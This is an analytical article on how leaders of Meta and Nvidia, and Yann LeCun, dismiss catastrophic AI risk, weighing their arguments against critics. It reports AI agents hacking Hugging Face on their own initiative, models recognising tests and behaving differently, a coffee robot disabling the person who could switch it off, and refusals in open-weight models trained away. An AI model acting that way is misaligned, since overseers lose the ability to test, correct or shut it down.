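# Large technology firms whose leaders dismiss catastrophic AI risk

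## What it means for a company's leaders to dismiss catastrophic AI risk

The leaders of some of the richest companies that build or supply advanced artificial intelligence publicly reject warnings that the technology could cause a catastrophe. Two prominent examples are Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and trains its own AI models, and Nvidia, which designs the chips that much of the industry uses. The heads of some other developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, issue such warnings themselves. A company may take fewer precautions if its chief executive thinks the danger is imaginary, but an interview with the executive cannot establish whether it does.

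### Catastrophe and the two routes to it

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass casualties or worse. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most people who warn of AI catastrophe mean something far larger. Existential risk is the most extreme kind of catastrophic risk, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control over its own future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002) for threats that could cause human extinction or destroy the potential of intelligent life originating on Earth. An executive can dismiss extinction as science fiction and still accept that a model might help someone kill thousands of people.

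One route to catastrophe is misuse, in which AI makes it easier for a person to do deliberate harm. The added risk depends on uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what that person could already do with a search engine, a textbook or an older model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

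The other route is loss of control, in which people permanently lose the ability to direct, contain or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for this. The system must have abilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans, it must tend to use them against its operators' wishes, and people must have deployed it with enough access to do damage. Nobody has to intend harm, since training can leave a model with a goal that its makers did not intend. In one small experiment that their report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Governments have recognised both routes. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes a ministerial statement that lists both AI that helps with chemical or biological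 weapons and AI that evades human oversight.

Experts disagree widely about the risk of losing control of AI. Some consider human extinction a plausible result. Others reply that AI will never acquire the abilities it would need, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Since some experts are sceptical too, an executive's scepticism alone is not evidence of bad faith.

### Five kinds of dismissal

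A dismissal is a public statement that catastrophic AI risk is impossible, remote, easily managed, less important than another danger, or promoted for selfish reasons. These claims commit the speaker to different things, but speakers often conflate them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made all five, most of them within a few days in September 2026.

The strongest form of dismissal is to claim that an AI catastrophe cannot happen. Kumar reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Rejects AI Doomsday Fears* that Huang believes AI does not threaten humanity's survival. His position is less absolute than it sounds, because he also said that AI's risks can be managed safely, which concedes that there are some.

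Saying that catastrophe is far off is a weaker claim than saying it will never happen, though it can sound just as confident. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* that Huang put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero. Someone could agree with him and still expect a disaster in 2040. This kind of dismissal also depends on a forecast of how fast AI will improve, so a speaker should revise it if AI improves faster than they predicted.

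Another view is that ordinary engineering will handle the problem, much as it handled brakes and aircraft. According to *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026), Huang treats AI safety as mainly an engineering matter and wants companies to put engineers to work on safety and verification. Outsiders can check this dismissal against a company's behaviour better than the others, because if engineering is the answer, the company should be doing it and should have tests, safeguards and results to examine.

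A leader may also rank some other danger higher. Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, reports that Huang called existential fears a "distraction", which implies that something else deserves more attention. Such a ranking is little guide to a danger's absolute size, because a danger can rank second and still be intolerable.

The last argument is that the people giving the warnings are self-interested. Huang said "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", and added that he did not know what their motives were. Some of them may be self-interested, but that does not affect whether the warning is correct. The same suspicion applies to Huang. Hong notes that Nvidia's market value has climbed with demand for AI, so its chief executive has an obvious interest in people staying calm about it.

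Opposing a particular remedy is different from dismissing the risk. In the same interview Huang called concerns about AI safety legitimate, and argued that governments should hold companies to existing law before writing new rules for AI. A person could put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still oppose a given bill because they think it would fail, entrench the largest firms, or push development abroad. Someone who finds talk of extinction absurd may also favour strict rules on chatbots for other reasons. A dismissal has to include a claim about how likely or how bad the harm is, so a statement only about a law, a pause or a licensing scheme does not count.

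### Open weights

Whatever its leaders believe, a company that trains a powerful model has to decide how to let people use it. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In a closed release, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and offers access through an app or a programming interface, so it can watch for abuse, block users, and change or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the company publishes the weights, and anyone can download them and run or retrain the model. People often call these models "open source", although most developers withhold the training data and code, and Meta also placed licence restrictions on its Llama models.

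An open release weakens each layer of protection. Filters that screen questions and answers are separate programs, so a user who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out. The refusals trained into the model are harder to remove, but further training on harmful examples can undo them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) refers to thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained to disable safeguards. The developer generally cannot see what users do with their copies. If it finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

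A company cannot take back a model once it has released the weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove the files, which will stop many casual users, but copies survive on private machines and other people can upload them again. This makes the decision different from most product launches, including the launch of a closed model, where a company that underestimates the model can correct the mistake soon after release.

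The case for open weights is nonetheless substantial. Researchers without hundreds of millions of dollars can study and improve a strong model, hospitals can keep their data on their own computers, and speakers of small languages can adapt it to their needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that open models spread power and reduce single points of failure. For a model too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may well outweigh the risk. But open models keep getting stronger, and the same document puts the best of them only several months behind the best closed ones.

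The most promising way to make an open model harder to abuse is to remove dangerous material from its training data. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that this prevents malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. Companies also defend open releases by pointing to marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what the public can already get. This measure is reasonable for a single release, but it can mislead over a series of releases, because each model raises the baseline for judging the next and many small increases can add up to a large one.

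### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A frontier safety framework is a company's published set of rules for testing its most capable models and for what it will do if they prove dangerous. In most of these rules, the company names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, and commits to a response if a model crosses that threshold. Under its framework, for instance, OpenAI requires safeguards and security controls for models at the "High" level, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. For models at the "Critical" level, which could open up new routes, OpenAI is to halt further development until its protections meet a stricter standard. The company tests a model, adds mitigations such as trained refusals or user monitoring, and then judges the risk that remains.

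At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, most large developers promised to publish a framework setting out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They agreed to do so before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists 16 signatories, including Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese firm Zhipu. The list later grew to 20, including Nvidia, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In the strongest clause, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep its risk below the thresholds.

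That promise is serious, but it leaves companies a good deal of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and others "as appropriate". It may change its approach later if it publicly explains why, and it may withhold commercially sensitive details. The commitments were voluntary and set no penalty for breaking them. California has since passed SB 53, which requires large developers to adopt and publish a framework, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. But Bengio and colleagues surveyed the field in early 2026 and found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's own judgement that a risk is acceptable. Frameworks also differed in how often companies test and in what they do when a model reaches a threshold, with some providing for deletion of the model's weights and others only for a pause.

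### Why the least careful developer matters

One might think that a single sceptical company makes little difference if the rest of the industry is cautious. Simple probability suggests otherwise. Suppose there are *n* developers, and that over some period developer *i* has a chance *p*ᵢ of causing a catastrophe. Its chance of not causing one is 1 − *p*ᵢ. If the failures are independent, the chance that nobody causes one is the product of those terms, and the chance that at least one developer does is

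P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If one grows careless and its chance rises to 10% while the others stay at 1%, the total becomes 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.90, or about 13.5%, so one company has nearly tripled the risk to everyone. The other four can do little to offset this, because the total would still be 10% even if they cut their own risk to zero.

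The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The calculation also wrongly assumes that the failures are independent, when developers copy one another's methods and probably share blind spots. That error has a limited effect, because with these individual figures the total must lie between 10% and 14% however the failures are related. It is a more serious weakness that the sum treats all five systems as equally capable. A careless company whose models trail far behind may have little power to cause a catastrophe, so the worry is about the least careful *capable* developer. The formula also holds each company's risk fixed, but one firm's haste may push its rivals to hurry, or the careful firms' systems might help contain the careless firm's mistakes, which would lower the total. Open weights also complicate the count, because everyone who retrains a powerful published model becomes,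 in effect, another developer.

Large incumbents are well placed to remain capable AI developers. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it can spend heavily on models and give them away. No cloud provider can impose conditions on what it trains, because it owns vast computing power. More than three billion people use its apps, so a new model can reach a large part of humanity without Meta having to win new customers. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of the shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Other investors cannot outvote him, which makes his personal opinion of the risk unusually important. Nvidia's profits, by contrast, come from the AI boom itself, and Huang does not control a majority of the votes.

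Some of these advantages also make caution easier. A company that does not need AI revenue can delay a model for six months, or never release it, more easily than a start-up that is running out of money.

### What statements, frameworks and releases can show

A leader's public statements show the position they take openly, and several years of statements can reveal a change of mind, but they are less reliable evidence of private belief. Executives speak to investors, regulators, recruits and courts at the same time, and one who worries in private may have good commercial reasons to sound relaxed. Public statements also don't show the views of the staff who test the company's AI systems, who may take the danger more seriously than the chief executive does.

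A written framework is more specific, and the company has put its name to it. Readers can compare versions to see whether a limit has changed, but they cannot tell from the document whether the company followed it. If a company reports that a model stayed below every threshold, the model may be safe, the company may have set the thresholds high, or the tests may have missed something. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release.

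Releases are the strongest evidence because they are things the company did. Publishing a model's weights shows that the company was prepared to accept some irreversible risk. The decision to publish or withhold weights may still have nothing to do with safety, since a firm can withhold them to protect a lead over its rivals or publish them to undercut those rivals. If no catastrophe follows, that also proves little, because even the careless developer in the example, with its 10% chance of catastrophe over the period, would avoid one 90% of the time.

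## What Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun said about AI risk from 2017 to 2025

For most of these years Zuckerberg said little about catastrophic AI risk, and he has seldom explained his view in enough detail for outsiders to examine it. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, made the detailed public case against warnings of catastrophe. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could end in catastrophe, but LeCun thinks they are wrong.

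### Zuckerberg in 2017 and 2024

Zuckerberg took questions on Facebook Live on 23 July 2017. Elon Musk had recently called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, and TechCentral reported that Zuckerberg was asked about Musk's wish for early regulation. Zuckerberg said he did not understand "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and he called their attitude "pretty irresponsible" (Axios, 2017). He expected AI to improve daily life in many ways within five to ten years and objected to calls for a slowdown. He conceded that people can use any technology for good or bad, and added that "you need to be careful about how you build it" (SlashGear, *Billionaire AI Battle*, 2017).

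Musk replied on Twitter two days later: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." Zuckerberg posted again the same day and, according to Fortune (2017), mentioned a Facebook paper that had just won an award at a computer-vision conference. The paper had no bearing on whether Musk was right, though it may have shown that Zuckerberg employed good researchers.

In his answer, Zuckerberg mostly treated the risk as easy to manage, since he thought careful building would deal with it. His word "irresponsible" also implies that alarm does more damage than the risk itself. His objection to a slowdown does not count as dismissing the risk, because it concerns a remedy. He gave no probability and did not explain why people would stay in control of a machine more capable than they are.

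Zuckerberg offered more of an argument on 23 July 2024, in an open letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Much of the letter was commercial. Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, quotes his wish to avoid "a competitor's closed ecosystem" and his point that giving models away does not undercut Meta's revenue as it would a rival's. In a section on safety, he concluded that "open source AI will be safer than the alternatives". He distinguished unintended harm, which in his view included most of the catastrophic scenarios, from deliberate harm. He argued that openness would reduce unintended harm because many people could inspect the models, and would help against deliberate harm because, if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to check bad actors.

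Zuckerberg again claimed that the risk is manageable, but here he described how. His point about inspection is based on ordinary open-source software, where a programmer can read the code and find the flaw. Nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights in that way, so inspection helps less with AI. His point about computing power is plausible for spam or hacking, where a well-equipped defender can block most attacks and recover from the rest. It is weaker for a biological weapon, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and having more computing power does not make people immune.

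### LeCun's argument

LeCun explained his position most clearly in an interview that The Hub, a Canadian outlet, recorded before a public debate in June 2023. He called AI safety "just another engineering problem". That view rests on claims about what goals machines will have, how far today's technology can go, how engineers could control better technology, and how they will find its faults.

LeCun argued that people compete for dominance because evolution made them a social species with a hierarchy, like baboons and chimpanzees. He said that orangutans have no desire to dominate, and that even among humans, the smartest are not generally the ones who want to lead. In his view, machines did not evolve and will have whatever drives people give them, so people can make them subservient.

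The best reply is that a machine does not need a desire for dominance to act as if it had one. Bengio told The Hub that self-preservation is a useful step towards almost any goal, and that a system trying to preserve itself may then need to control its surroundings, including the people in them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had made the same point to LeCun in a long Facebook exchange in 2019, using the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and a person nearby will switch it off with probability *p* before it gets there. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected score is 1 − *p*. If it can disable the person first, its expected score is 1. Disabling the person is therefore the better plan for any *p* above zero, even though the robot has no ambition or fear of death.

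LeCun answered that nobody would be foolish enough to give a powerful machine such a bare objective, and that its designers would add terms to protect people. This works in the example. If the robot loses *c* points for disabling the person, that plan scores 1 − *c*, and the robot leaves the person alone whenever *c* is greater than *p*. But the designers had to think of that shortcut to penalise it. If a machine were better than its designers at finding shortcuts, they would have to anticipate ones that they could not find themselves. Few of LeCun's critics claim that intelligence entails a wish to rule, and he is right that it does not. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and one of his opponents in the debate, pointed out that humans have exterminated other species mostly as a by-product of wanting something else, such as money from cleared rainforest.

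LeCun thinks the danger is distant because he has a low opinion of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Meta's Llama. He holds that these models, which learn by predicting the next word in a text, cannot really plan and have no proper model of the physical world. Human-level AI will therefore require a design that nobody has invented, and he compares asking how to make it safe to asking for safe turbojets in 1930. Bengio agreed in 2023 that the models lacked deliberate reasoning, but he said the missing pieces might take a few years or several decades to find, and governments needed to start preparing in either case. LeCun's old friend Hinton had meanwhile shortened his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, by LeCun's account from 50 or 100 years to perhaps 20. LeCun replied that such a system would not appear overnight and that people would have to build it deliberately,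 in stages.

In the same interview he said that language models are "intrinsically unsafe", and that anyone who believed scaling them up would produce human-level intelligence should expect the result to be unsafe too. He was not worried, because he did not believe scaling would achieve this. He bet that language models would disappear within five years, as developers replaced them with systems that could plan and were easier to control.

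### Language models by late 2026

That bet runs until mid-2028, but by late 2026 it looked poor. The leading developers still built their systems on language models, which they now also trained to reason at length and use tools. Those systems had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics and were finishing software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. Both are hard to do without planning, in the ordinary sense.

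LeCun has partly adjusted his position. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that current AI replays knowledge people have already accumulated, but he made an exception for mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). The exception is technically defensible, since a computer can often check a proof or a program automatically, which gives a model endless material to practise on. But it is awkward for his argument, because software development includes breaking into computers and writing better AI, two of the abilities that worry people most.

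LeCun's doubts about language models' grasp of the physical world have held up better. At the RAISE summit in July 2026, he again called language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*) and argued for "world models", which learn how things behave from video and other sensory data. He may be right that robots need world models. But a system with a poor grasp of how objects fall can still do a great deal of harm through a computer, so this weakness does little to guarantee safety.

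LeCun has also become more relaxed about language models. He had earlier called them "intrinsically unsafe", but in Seoul he said that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers. Users of open weights can train such refusals away. If language models turn out to be enough for superintelligence, LeCun's 2023 position is a reason for alarm.

### Guardrails and gradual engineering

The system that LeCun wants to build instead would be safe by design. He described it in a 2022 paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", and later called the approach "objective-driven AI". The machine would first estimate the current state of the world. For each plan it was considering, a world model would predict what would happen, and a separate module would score the prediction by adding up costs:

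total cost = cost of failing the task + cost of breaking each guardrail

The machine would then carry out the plan with the lowest total. Engineers would set the guardrails, such as a large penalty for injuring someone, and the machine could not change them. A language model's refusals are only learned behavior, which a cleverly worded request can get around. In LeCun's design, a request could change the task but not the guardrails.

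This would be a real improvement if it worked. Its weakness is that someone has to define "injuring someone" as a quantity that a computer can calculate from its own predictions. A gap in the definition or an error in the world model can give a harmful plan a misleadingly low cost, and the machine searches for low-cost plans. Bengio objected in 2023 that it is "very hard to ask the machine to do what we intend", and that a small mismatch can grow. LeCun has compared guardrails to laws, which people also write imperfectly and amend. He conceded to The Hub that nobody had built his solution, "so we don't know if it works", yet a few moments later he said he was not worried because he had a solution.

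LeCun relies on gradual engineering to make AI safe. He compares AI to jet engines, which were once dangerous but which people now fly on without worrying because engineers put enormous effort into making them reliable. He expects developers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, keep them in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and make them more capable step by step. He also argues that buyers will not want dangerous machines. If AI cannot be made safe, he said, "we're just not going to build it", and he cited the nuclear-powered cars of the 1950s as a precedent.

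Engineers made jets safe partly by studying crashes and fixing the faults they found, but a permanent loss of control over AI would leave no chance to fix the fault. The method also depends on finding faults, and an AI system may behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Tegmark doubted that companies would stop, since commercial pressure had already led them to connect models to the internet and teach them to code, which researchers had long advised against. He added that drug companies also asked for trust before governments made them prove that their products were safe. LeCun responds to these objections by arguing that proceeding in small steps limits the damage from each failure.

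In July 2026, an incident cast some doubt on that answer when OpenAI's agents hacked the hosting site Hugging Face on their own initiative. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes LeCun as saying that the agents did what people had asked of them, but "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed" and the incident was "totally preventable". He may well be right about the cause, and the failure was recoverable, as he would predict. But in 2023 he had offered the sandbox as a reason for confidence, and he now says that many AI companies do not understand cybersecurity, so such failures could keep happening even if they are preventable.

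This argument is also in tension with LeCun's enthusiasm for open weights, because a developer cannot keep a published model in a sandbox or turn it off. A user could presumably delete a guardrail from the code of an objective-driven system. On misuse, LeCun replies that good people are more numerous and better funded than bad ones and will have more powerful AI. Zuckerberg wrote something similar a year later. Tegmark's counterexample to LeCun was a mass shooter with a superintelligent assistant.

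### The Munk Debate

The Hub recorded its interviews for a debate held in Toronto on 22 June 2023, part of a Canadian series called the Munk Debates. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Tegmark spoke for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it.

LeCun and Mitchell reached the same conclusion for different reasons. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was coming and said that people would make it safe. Mitchell thought AI would remain well below human level for a long time, and that society was resilient enough to absorb the damage from misuse. She also raised the charge of self-interest, remarking that it is "great marketing" to say your product could destroy humanity. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) suggests that her harder line made LeCun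 sound moderate by comparison. Von Wendt, who openly sides with Bengio and Tegmark, also reports that LeCun compared the chance of extinction from AI to that from an asteroid, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. It is difficult to see how LeCun could justify such a low probability when his safety design was untested.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion that AI is an existential threat, 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. An early count gave 61% to 39%, and the corrected figures were 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists the result as a win for LeCun and Mitchell, because the series awards victory to the side that gains support. The swing was three points and the number of people who answered the email is unknown, so the safest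 reading is that hardly any of them changed their minds.

### LeCun's influence at Meta and his departure

LeCun had less power over products than his title of chief AI scientist suggests. Zuckerberg recruited him in 2013 to run a new research laboratory, FAIR, which LeCun did until 2018, when he stepped down to concentrate on his own research. He said in a November 2025 post, paraphrased in Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Role in Llama AI Models* (2025), that he had not worked directly on any Llama model. A small FAIR team in Paris made the first generation, and a separate product organisation made the next three.

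LeCun clearly intervened only once, when he argued for publishing the weights of Llama 2 in 2023. According to Goldman, Meta's leaders debated the release in weekly calls. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, then the head of FAIR, argued that an open release would improve the model faster and more cheaply and help Meta catch up. Other executives worried about lost revenue and about legal liability if someone used the model for hacking. Zuckerberg listened to all sides and then, as LeCun recalls it, said, "Okay, we're just going to do it." LeCun therefore influenced the most consequential release of the period, but only as an advocate. In Goldman's account, the executives argued mainly about competition and liability, and there is no sign that LeCun's views on extinction decided the outcome.

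LeCun's influence shrank in 2025. Meta published misleading test results for Llama 4, which came out that April, and LeCun later said that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, according to Windows Central. Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Quartz reports that Zuckerberg personally approached more than 45 OpenAI researchers with packages of up to $100 million. In July he made Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, chief scientist of the new division. LeCun insisted in a post, quoted by Briefly's *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun clarifies his role*, that "My role and FAIR's mission are unchanged." But SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun's exit highlights tensions in Meta's shifting AI strategy* (2025) notes that after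 the restructuring he reported to Wang instead of Chris Cox, the chief product officer.

On 19 November 2025 LeCun confirmed that he was leaving Meta after 12 years to found a company that would continue his research on systems that understand the physical world. Meta was to be a partner, according to The Star's *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun leaving for startup* (2025). He was blunter about his reasons in a *Financial Times* interview, which The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises. He said that the new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled", meaning devoted to large language models, that he suspected people at Meta wanted him to stop calling those models a dead end, and that staying had become "politically difficult". He was leaving over the direction and management of Meta's research, and he did not complain that the company was too careless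 or too cautious about safety.

Since then LeCun has become harsher about the people who give warnings. In June 2026 he said that blocking an AI because you believe it is dangerous is medieval obscurantism, and *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA* (Alcolea, 2026) takes its headline from that remark. In the October interview with Forlini he said he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents and called Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, "completely deluded". He also said that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. In Seoul he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. In 2023 he had mostly argued that the risk was remote and manageable, but he now adds that those who disagree have bad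 motives or poor judgement. As executive chairman of a company that is developing an alternative to language models, he has a commercial interest in criticising them, but he said much the same at Meta, where by 2025 it did not benefit him.

### Superintelligence as Meta's goal

On 30 July 2025, while LeCun was still Meta's chief scientist, Zuckerberg explained the new goal in a letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*. "Developing superintelligence is now in sight," he wrote. He reported "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and called the improvement slow but undeniable. He said Meta would give everyone a personal superintelligence to help them pursue their own aims. Near the end, he wrote that the technology would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing them and "careful about what we choose to open source".

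Zuckerberg was not dismissing AI risk in these statements. He thought superintelligence was in sight, so he could no longer call its dangers remote, and he did not try to. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, read the sentence on open source as a sign that Meta might scale back its releases. That was a reasonable inference, but Zuckerberg had expressed similar caution before. In an April 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that Meta would not open-source a model if a qualitative change in its abilities made doing so irresponsible.

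Zuckerberg remained optimistic and still believed that spreading a technology widely is the best protection against its dangers. Right after promising to be careful, he wrote that a free society has to "empower people as much as possible". The danger he described at most length was that others would direct superintelligence centrally, automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live on "a dole of its output". He did not mention biological weapons or loss of control, and he named no test that a model would have to fail before Meta withheld it. He also still decided whether to release a model, as he had with Llama 2. Fortune (2026) reports that when Meta returned to open models in August 2026, he published an essay arguing for them.

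For years, Meta's chief scientist had told the public not to worry because language models could never become superintelligent. The company was now spending billions of dollars on the assumption that they could, and Zuckerberg gave no other reason not to worry in his letter.

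## Zuckerberg's 2026 argument that spreading superintelligence keeps people safe

In 2026, Zuckerberg gave the explanation missing from his 2025 letter. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, is safest when everyone has it. This is the balance-of-power argument, in which people and their AI systems will check one another. Zuckerberg thinks this is safer than trusting a few careful institutions with the technology. He made the case briefly in a *Wall Street Journal* article on 28 July, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), and at length on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words.

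### The argument step by step

Zuckerberg does not set out numbered premises, but his reasoning in the essay runs roughly as follows:

1. People's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone.
2. If a few people, companies or governments hold the power of superintelligence, or if an AI holds it, everyone else will be worse off.
3. People and institutions with competing interests check one another when all of them have access to superintelligence, and this leads to good outcomes.
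4. People will adopt only agents that they trust to serve their goals. If billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, developers must have solved alignment with individuals.
5. AI systems that improve themselves will not upset the balance as long as most computing power serves people's own goals.
6. Therefore the best and most realistic way to keep people safe is to give superintelligence to everyone.

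Zuckerberg presents a choice between a single superintelligence and a superintelligence for everyone. But even if a monopoly would be bad, several accountable institutions could hold the strongest systems, or governments could agree that nobody should build them yet.

Zuckerberg is right that one system cannot give everyone what they want, since two people may want the same house. But those who fear catastrophe ask for much less than universal benevolence. People who disagree about religion and taxes nearly all want to avoid dying in a pandemic, and an AI that disappoints half of them could still let its operators switch it off. Zuckerberg's example is a model that refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. That is a fair complaint about preachy software, but it is little evidence of whether developers can contain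 a dangerous system.

### Concentrated power

Zuckerberg's case is strongest on concentrated power. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who could refuse an order. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing those people's work, and that its developers could give it secret loyalties. Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous course is for leading labs to keep the powerful models they train for themselves. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, though hostile to his argument, grants that concentrated AI power is "terrifying". Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

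There are other ways to protect against this besides giving everyone superintelligence. Davidson and his co-authors recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties, training them to refuse to help with coups, and giving several independent bodies access to the most powerful systems. These measures would spread power among institutions without giving the same abilities to anyone who wants to poison people.

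Zuckerberg's plan also seems unlikely to spread power very far. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long favoured decentralised AI, objected that Meta would distribute access but keep control of the system, which he called "home ownership in a company town" (described in Shimabukuro 2026). Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, points out that Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's computing power. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people, but those who want more computing power would bid for it in an auction, so the richest users could still have the most capable help.

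Open weights partly address this objection, because Meta cannot cut off someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, said Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

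### Lawyers and hackers

Zuckerberg asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person would have an unfair advantage in court, even when they were in the wrong. He argues that if everyone had such a lawyer, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today, when one side can often afford better help.

The example is persuasive because a trial is an unusually well-organised conflict, in which each side knows its opponent, both argue under fixed rules, and a judge can enforce the result. If both lawyers improve equally, neither client gains an advantage. But someone who releases a virus does not have to wait for the other side to respond. The auction also weakens the example, because a corporation could buy its lawyer far more computing power than a tenant could.

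His cybersecurity example is closer to a real danger. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, he writes, but if everyone had one, defenders would use it to find and repair the flaws. Simple arithmetic gives this some support. Suppose attackers and defenders each independently find a share *x* of the flaws in a program, and defenders fix every flaw they find. The share that attackers can exploit is the share they find and defenders miss:

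exploitable share = x(1 − x)

When attackers and defenders each find 10% of the flaws, attackers can exploit 9% of all the flaws. That share rises to 25% when each side finds half, and falls to about 1% when each finds 99%. Better tools for everyone therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe reached a similar result with more general models in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019).

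Zuckerberg could be wrong about the next few years even if he is right about the long run. The formula also overestimates defenders, because it assumes that they repair every flaw as soon as they find it, whereas many hospitals and water companies run old software that they seldom update. He recognises this problem, and wants labs to help secure critical infrastructure and to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that its engineers can patch weaknesses before release. He also cites Hugging Face, which used widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities after its security incident.

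Zuckerberg writes that society must ensure that those who keep bad actors in check "always have a greater balance of power and resources", and that these defenders will sometimes have more advanced models too. This is sensible, but it changes the argument, because safety then depends on an advantage for the defenders, which equal access does not provide. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for speeding up defensive technologies in particular. In 2025 he also proposed that governments acquire the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two in an emergency, so support for decentralisation does not rule out support for emergency limits on computing.

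### Biological weapons

Defence is harder in biology than in software. A company can send a software patch to millions of machines in a day, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and injected into people. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. A superintelligence could have saved only a few days at the design stage. It might help more with trials and manufacturing, but an engineered virus could spread in the meantime.

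Zuckerberg proposes tighter control of the physical production and distribution of harmful materials, and faster approval of new treatments. Both are good ideas whatever one thinks of open models. He also says that labs should keep reducing biological risks in their models, and that the subject warrants "additional humility" because there are few historical precedents. He notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, and that this has rarely become a significant problem.

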